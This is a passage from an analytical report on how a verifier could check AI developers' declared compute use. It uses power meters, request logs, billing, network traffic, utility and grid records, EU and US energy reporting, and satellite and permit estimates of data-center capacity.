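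Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary serving because the model keeps changing. After a round of answers, the training software adjusts the parameters and sends the new version to the chips that generate answers. Whether this cycle is visible depends on how the developer arranges the work. Sharma and colleagues describe three arrangements.

In one arrangement, the same GPUs alternate between generating answers and training. They all switch tasks together, so a large run could produce a repeating pattern in power use even at the site meter. The pattern could be slow and uneven, since each round lasts until the longest answer is complete.

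In another arrangement, one group of GPUs generates and another trains, and each group waits while the other works. A meter on a rack of generating GPUs would show power rising when they work and falling when they wait. At the site meter, the rise in one group's power would partly cancel the fall in the other's.

The groups can also work at the same time, with the training group using answers from a slightly older version of the model. The Olmo developers ran their reinforcement learning this way. Their generating GPUs drew an estimated 600 W each and their training GPUs, which were mostly waiting, only 130 to 220 W. On a rack meter, the generating GPUs would look like a busy commercial service and the training GPUs like a lightly used one.

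The generating GPUs might still show one sign of research inference. In one version of the overlapping arrangement, they pause with answers half finished, load the new parameters, rebuild their stored calculations and continue. A simultaneous dip in power across many racks, repeated all day, would be unusual for a service that runs one fixed model, but less so for a platform like the one Nixon and colleagues studied, which hosted 9,174 models over the year, many with sparse traffic. Nobody appears to have tested whether these dips can be recognized in meter readings. The operator could also spread them out by letting answers finish at different times before updating each group of chips.

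### Small training runs beside inference

Research agents often launch small training experiments, so finding such runs among declared customer serving could point to research. Kimpson tested the hardest version of this, with training and inference running as two programs on one GPU. There was only one run for each intended training share (a quarter, half and three-quarters of the time). With a complete reference, the detector flagged every window of all three runs, but the margin was thin for the run in which the GPU's driver alone divided the time.

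A site meter is much less likely to detect these experiments. The facility simulation by Kimpson and colleagues includes small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background that should not raise an alarm. A site that used 90% of its AI power for research agents and 10% for the experiments they launched would closely match that background.

Small training jobs can also be commercial. More than half of the models on Nixon and colleagues' platform were private models that customers had deployed, including versions they had fine-tuned. A cloud company that sells fine-tuning would run such jobs alongside inference every day.

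### Request logs

If power data cannot identify the user, the verifier needs records that do, the most direct being the request log. Nixon and colleagues' log lists each request's model, anonymized user, serving machine, start and finish times, and numbers of input, output and cached tokens. It contains no text, but a verifier could use it to separate the tokens processed for the developer's accounts from those processed for everyone else's. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would also record whether the output is used in training.

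To rely on such a log, the verifier must trust that the operator's software recorded every request and attached the right user to each. A power meter can help check whether the requests are complete. Wang and colleagues used request logs to predict GPU power second by second in 27 replays of recorded commercial traffic, and the predictions had a median correlation of 0.83 with the measured power. If an operator deleted or invented a large block of requests, the log would probably fit the meter readings less well. This comparison cannot check whether the users are right, because a research request logged under a customer's name uses the same power at the same time as it would under its true name.

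Re-running requests has the same limit. *DiFR* (2025) reviews methods in which the provider supplies a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check it. A match shows that the text is consistent with the declared model, but does not prove that the model generated it, since a dishonest provider could calculate fingerprints for text from elsewhere. A match also does not identify who requested the text.

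### Bills and customer identities

Billing records bring in a second party. A customer has its own invoices and usage figures, and a bank has a record of the payment, so an operator would need outside help to invent a large account. A verifier could ask customers to confirm a random sample of their declared use. If it picks *n* units of use at random, in proportion to tokens, and a share *f* of the declared customer tokens is false, the chance of missing every false one is

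$$(1 - f)^n$$

If 10% of entries are false and the verifier checks 50, the chance of finding no false entry is about 0.5%. This assumes that nobody confirms a false entry. An operator could defeat the checks by setting up a separate company that buys inference and does research on the developer's behalf. The verifier would therefore have to trust that the customers are independent, or investigate who owns the largest ones.

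Bills are also poor evidence of how much some customers use. Free users have no invoices, and a flat monthly subscription costs the same however many tokens the subscriber uses. For these users, the verifier would depend on account records, which are easier to fabricate than bills. Nixon and colleagues noticed groups of accounts that became active together, and suggest that one party may have spread its traffic over several accounts to stay within the platform's limits. A developer could similarly divide its research among invented users.

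Identity checks would make that harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do, and to keep records for regulators. Extending these duties from training to inference means dealing with huge numbers of small, automated requests and intruding further on users' privacy. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. Here, too, the party that would check identities has a reason to misstate them, so an outside body would have to do or audit the checks.

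### Data entering and leaving the site

Answers to customers normally have to leave the data center, while synthetic training data can stay inside. A verifier could put its own recorder on the external network links and count the traffic without decrypting it. If far less data left than the declared customer tokens require, either the declaration is false or the customers' software is running on site. The second explanation is realistic because some customers rent ordinary servers next to the AI chips to run their agents.

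Enough outgoing traffic to account for customer serving would prove little, because text takes up so little space that an operator could easily generate dummy traffic. The eight B200s that Zand and colleagues tested produced about 11,000 tokens per second, or 44 kilobytes per second at roughly four bytes per token. A thousand such servers would send 44 megabytes per second, before encryption and other overhead. Research output may also leave the site legitimately, for example when the developer's staff or experiments are elsewhere. The verifier would have to trust that its recorders cover every link and that the destinations belong to real customers.

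Incoming data could be more revealing when reinforcement learning is split between two sites. If one site generates answers and the other trains the model, the training site has to send the new parameters back. A model with a trillion parameters in 8-bit form takes up a terabyte, far more than ordinary text prompts, so the operator would need to explain frequent transfers of that size. The operator could shrink them by compressing the changes or by adjusting only a small part of the model.

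A verifier could also count all inference as research unless an independent customer confirms it. Suppose the metered energy implies 10 million chip-hours of inference, and re-run samples indicate that the confirmed requests needed 7 million. The other 3 million would count toward the research limit. An operator would then gain nothing by leaving its own agents' requests unidentified. But an honest company with many free users, or with inefficient serving software, would appear to do more research than it does.

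## Grid, utility and satellite data as independent evidence

All the comparisons so far require a meter reading that the verifier can trust. Until the verifier has its own meters, the closest substitutes are records that utilities, governments and satellite companies already collect for other purposes. Some of these records could also reveal an undeclared data center, which meters at declared sites cannot.

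### What the existing records contain

| Record | Who measures | How often | Smallest unit | Who can see it | Could the operator alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter and bill | Utility | Usually every 15 to 60 minutes, with a monthly bill | One meter or account | Utility and customer | Only by tampering or by using another source of power |
| Grid operator's records | Grid operator and utilities | Seconds to hours | A substation or large customer | Grid operator and regulators | Not the metered flow, but it supplies the forecasts |
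| Proposed US survey | Data-center operator | Yearly | A site of 1 MW or more | Statistics agency; the public sees totals | Yes |
| EU database | Data-center operator | Yearly | A data center of 500 kW or more | EU and national governments; the public sees totals | Yes |
| Irish statistics | Network operator | Quarterly | The whole country | Everyone | Not directly |
| Permits | Applicant, with review by local authorities | Once per project or change | A generator or building | Often everyone | It can misstate or change its plans |
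| Satellite photographs | Satellite companies and space agencies | Days to months | A building or cooling unit | Anyone, free or for a fee | It can hide equipment |
| Thermal images | Drone or aircraft crews | At each flight | A generator or cooling unit | Whoever commissions the flight | Only by changing what runs at that moment |

The utility's meter is the strongest evidence on this list. The utility owns it and loses money if it reads low, so it has a reason to prevent tampering. But a verifier needs the customer's consent or a legal power to see the readings. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release, says that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential and that landowners and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A declaration scheme could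 make each operator authorize its utility to send readings straight to the verifier, so that the operator could not edit them on the way.

Grid operators usually learn of a large site before it opens, because it needs a grid connection. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, proposed a registry of large electricity users. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that PJM could cut these users' power during shortages. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, describes an October filing in which the Department of Energy favored continuous tracking of whether each project enters service, shrinks or stalls. The department wants to charge customers for the new power plants they make necessary, but a verifier could use the same record to learn when a site started up.

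The Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) says that federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in such a registry. It also says that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026. The act would add computing sites to Form 861, an existing federal survey that utilities fill in. Its figures would therefore be more independent of the operator than answers to a questionnaire for data centers.

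### The US survey of data centers

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has no nationwide measurements of data-center electricity use. In March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies, with web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one of its data centers. This is not enough data to calculate a company's total consumption.

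In an April 2026 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA listed the subjects of the pilots, including annual electricity use, on-site generation, server metrics and PUE. A verifier would want all of these for the same site, but each respondent received only some of the questions. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states, to finish by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey. The senators had argued in their own letter, posted on Warren's website, that EIA already has the authority to require responses, citing a 1974 law that lets it demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

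EIA published its proposal for the national survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarizes the notice. The survey would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year, with each response taking about 8.7 hours. The first survey would run in 2027 and collect data for 2026. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether responses would be mandatory. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

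EIA would publish only aggregate results, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. That law also limits the use of identifiable answers to statistical purposes, so EIA could not give a company's form to a verifier without the company's consent. Even with consent, the verifier would receive a self-reported annual figure.

The survey could still help indirectly. If EIA published typical PUEs for different kinds of data center, a verifier could judge whether an operator's PUE was unusual. The public totals would not show whether a particular declaration was true.

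### European reporting and Irish meters

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report to a European database. They submit figures for the previous calendar year each May.

The regulation also requires operators to measure total energy where each supply enters the data center, with a separate figure for backup generators, and to measure the computing equipment's energy, normally at the uninterruptible power supply. They must keep a record of the measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which would help an inspector reconstruct an old figure. The total includes fuels used for cooling as well as electricity, so it can legitimately exceed the utility's reading.

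Only the European Commission and the country concerned can see the figures for a single data center. The public sees totals for each country and for the EU on the Commission's online dashboard.

Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a draft regulation of July 2026 that would give each data center a public label with grades from A to G for PUE and water use. The first labels would appear by August 15, 2027. Grade A covers every PUE up to 1.15, so the grade alone would leave a site's computing energy uncertain by as much as 15%. The draft also lets operators subtract the energy they use to upgrade waste heat for reuse, which lowers the reported PUE. A verifier that divided a meter reading by this lower PUE would overestimate the energy that reached the computers.

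The draft also moves the point where computing energy is measured from the power distribution units to the racks, so a site's reported computing energy could fall slightly from one year to the next even if its workload stays the same. Auditing is only something that a review due by the end of 2028 might consider.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes data centers' quarterly electricity consumption from the network operator's meters, so the figures don't rely on data-center operators. Data centers used about 7,000 GWh in 2024, or 22% of the country's metered electricity. These totals are good evidence about the industry but almost useless for checking one company. A hidden project that drew 10 MW all quarter would add about 22 GWh to a total of roughly 1,750 GWh, an increase of a little over 1% that ordinary growth could easily explain.

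The energy figures that the EU's AI Act requires for individual models may not be independent of the compute figures. If a developer does not know a model's energy consumption, Annex XI of the act lets it base the figure on the computational resources used.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and calculates its energy use as 1.8 GWh by assuming 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour. A verifier who converts the 1.8 GWh back to FLOP will get the declared number. If the run was twice as large, the two figures would still agree because both would be half their true values. The documentation would have to state whether the energy was metered before a verifier could use it as a check.

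### Estimating a site's power from outside

Photographs and permits can give an estimate without the operator's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers describes looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear land and put up a roof, but Epoch AI needs commercial images with pixels no larger than about 30 cm to count the fans on a cooling unit.

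The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves as heat. Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and number of fans, using specifications for hundreds of products, and then calculates

$$\text{computing power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI calculates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by a peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which it usually assumes is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

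Epoch AI's model gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion. Few cases allow such a direct check. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value, after some tuning on the same data. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

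Mistakes can be much larger when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. The model does not apply to Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of accelerators, because they have no obvious outside fans.

Air permits are a second source of evidence. A data center normally needs one for its backup diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the total can indicate roughly how much power the site needs, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six power estimates from different sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

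Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the electrical power of its computing equipment by the power per chip, which includes the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. For an Nvidia GB200, this is about 2.09 kW per GPU, so a site with 100 MW of computing equipment would hold about 48,000 GPUs. If the site's power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the number could be between 34,000 and 67,000.

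Ardestani and colleagues described a Meta site with 83,000 GB200s, which allows a rough test of this last step. Dividing the site's 150 MW by 2.09 kW per GPU gives 72,000 GPUs. If the 150 MW also covers cooling, a peak PUE of 1.2 reduces the result to 60,000. Both results are too low, probably because Meta's racks need less power per GPU than Epoch AI assumes.

### How 1.9 gigawatts became 1.7 million H100s

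Companies sometimes publish their power capacity but not their chip data. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, based on peak rates.

OpenAI did not specify whether the 1.9 GW included cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only computing equipment. Epoch's central estimate for the power of that equipment is 1.95 GW, after allowing for this uncertainty, rounding and possible errors in the figure.

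The second step is to guess the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia GPUs on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia sold, with a delay of about three months for installation. The mix has a large effect on the estimate. One megawatt runs 688 H100s, since each needs about 1.45 kW including its share of other equipment. The same power runs only 478 GB200s, but each counts as 2.53 H100s, for a total of about 1,210 H100-equivalents. At 1,950 MW, OpenAI's fleet would amount to 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it were all H100s and 2.4 million if it were all GB200s. Epoch AI's 90% interval, which combines all these uncertainties, runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

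Spending gives a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Using that figure and GPU-hour prices at the time, Epoch AI calculates 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of the year, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the estimates are 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, a difference of about 30%.

Anthropic's figures are less consistent. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's Trainium. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity.

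### Capacity is not use

All these estimates describe what the equipment could do at its peak rate, so they would be the same if half the chips sat idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which gives the rounded figure of 1.7 million for OpenAI, notes that actual performance may differ from the specifications.

H100-equivalents must also be converted to physical chips before they can be compared with declared chip-hours. With Epoch AI's mix of chips, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would be roughly 1.2 million physical chips, which could provide at most about 860 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. If OpenAI declared 1.5 billion chip-hours for that month, the estimate would be good evidence of an error or an overstatement. Declarations of 500 million and 300 million would both be plausible, so the capacity estimate cannot show whether the operator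 left out 200 million chip-hours of research.

An outside analyst can't determine a site's energy use from its capacity alone. Even a fully occupied site can draw well below its rated power, as in Vercellino and colleagues' simulations. Multiplying rated power by the hours in a month therefore gives only an upper limit, which an honest operator might never approach.

Thermal images come closer to showing use. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images to find out when a data center starts operating. But a thermal image shows surface temperatures at one moment, and these also depend on the weather and the cooling design. Thermal images are far more reliable for telling whether a generator is running than for telling whether a site is at 60% or 80% load.

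### Power that bypasses the utility's meter

Some AI data centers generate part of their own electricity, often because they can install gas turbines sooner than the utility can connect them. The utility's meter does not record this power. Suppose a site takes 60 MW from the grid and 40 MW from its own turbines. If the verifier sees only the utility bill, the operator can declare roughly 60% of its compute use and the declaration will match the bill.

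xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how uncertain on-site generation can be. In spring 2025, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the site's 35 gas turbines were in use. Aerial thermal images commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that opposed the turbines, showed heat coming from 33 of them. The images were strong evidence that the turbines were running, but they could not show how many kilowatt-hours each one produced in a month.

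A verifier would need a meter on every generator. Gas bills are a weaker alternative. If a turbine converts between 30% and 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, 100 GWh of gas yields 30 to 40 GWh of electricity, so an estimate of 35 GWh could be off by about 14% either way before any conversion to chip-hours. A verifier could find the generators by looking for exhaust stacks in satellite images and searching air permits. EIA has an inventory of state air permits for generators, Form EIA-860S, and in March 2026 it sought to extend the form for three years.

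### Leased halls and shared meters

The utility's customer is often not the AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The chips at Colossus 1 now run Anthropic's workloads, although their location, owner and power supply have not changed. At Colossus 2, a site meter would record the combined electricity use of Anthropic and the site's owner.

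When several tenants share a data center, a verifier could check declared compute against electricity use for the whole site instead of for each developer. The owner would list its tenants and their chip-hours, each tenant would declare its own, and the verifier would check whether the total is consistent with the site's metered electricity use. The comparison fails if one tenant is outside the scheme, because another tenant could attribute hidden work to it. Meters on each tenant's racks would help, but a cloud company may move tenants between racks from day to day.

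Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using compute that Epoch AI estimates is equal to up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably doesn't control those chips. Unless the rules assign them to one company, both could leave them out of their declarations.

A utility account can also cover more or less than one site. One campus may have several meters, and one bill may cover several buildings or include offices. The European regulation requires a separate report for each data center on a campus. According to 商傳媒, the proposed US survey also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. In colocation data centers, where customers install their own servers, the European rules initially let the building's operator estimate and report on only part of the floor area. Before combining these figures with a utility bill, a verifier would have to check that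 they cover the same machines.

### What monthly and hourly readings can settle

If the utility sends its readings directly to the verifier, the verifier doesn't have to worry that the operator made them up. But the uncertainty about chip power, idle draw and cooling is still as large as in the monthly reconciliation of the hypothetical site.

Many bills for large customers also state the highest demand of the month, which puts an upper limit on how many chips could have run at once. If this was 55 MW at the invented site, dividing by the PUE of 1.2 leaves 45.8 MW for computing. All 50,000 chips draw at least 0.25 kW each, or 12.5 MW together, and each active chip draws another 0.85 kW. The remaining 33.3 MW is enough for about 39,000 active chips, so an operator that claimed to have run 48,000 at once would have to explain the discrepancy.

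Annual figures are much less useful for catching a short project. If the operator secretly used 5 million idle chip-hours for research in March, electricity consumption would rise by 5.1 GWh. That is 14% of the expected energy for March but only 1.2% of the total for the year.

Hourly readings are most useful for checking dates and declared shutdowns. Suppose the operator agrees to stop all work at the invented site for a week. The site should draw about 15 MW with every chip idle and about 66 MW with every chip active. A reading of 40 MW would correspond to about 24,500 active chips, and the 25 MW excess would be far larger than any plausible error in the idle draw. Filler computation would not be a convincing explanation, since there would be no training swings to smooth. Hourly readings are too infrequent to show the rhythm that identifies training.

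Grid and utility data could confirm declared growth in compute. If an operator declares that 10,000 new GB200s started work on June 1, the data center's load should rise by up to about 25 MW around that date. If the rise came in April, the declaration probably leaves out two months of use.

### Finding an undeclared site

An operator could avoid all of these checks by putting its hidden work in a data center that it does not declare. With 5,000 GB200s, enough for the kind of project that concerns Baker and colleagues, and a PUE of 1.2, such a site would draw about 12.5 MW. The grid as a whole would not reveal it, since PJM's summer peaks exceed 150,000 MW. The verifier would need records of individual customers or sites, and these have size thresholds:

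| Record | Smallest site covered | Approximate number of GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of computing equipment | 240 |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of computing equipment | 480 |
| US large-load registry | 50 MW of load | 20,000 at a PUE of 1.2 |

The 5,000-chip site is well above the thresholds for both surveys, but an operator that hides a data center from a verifier would presumably not fill in a questionnaire about it. The site is also too small for the large-load registry. The local utility would still have to bill someone for 12.5 MW, so utility billing records are the best place to look. A verifier could ask every utility for its customers above 5 MW and remove the known factories, hospitals and declared data centers. The remaining customers might include cryptocurrency mines, which also run day and night, and an inspector would have to visit or study images to distinguish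 them from undeclared data centers. This search would miss a site that runs entirely on its own turbines, or a few rented rows in someone else's declared data center.

Large sites are much harder to hide than small ones. While examining Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio, Epoch AI came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft data centers that it had not known about. But it estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), and it warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. A site's absence from the database is therefore only weak evidence that it does not exist.

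Sales records alone would not close this gap. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. By its estimate, 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The remaining 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, several times OpenAI's entire fleet, had been sold but were not yet in operation, so a verifier could not assume that chips without a known location were operating in secret.

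Searching utility records requires help from the site's host government. Satellite images don't require that help, so they are especially valuable for checking another state under a treaty. They are harder to interpret abroad, because permits may not be public and, in countries such as China, a building often covers the substation that would help identify a data center.
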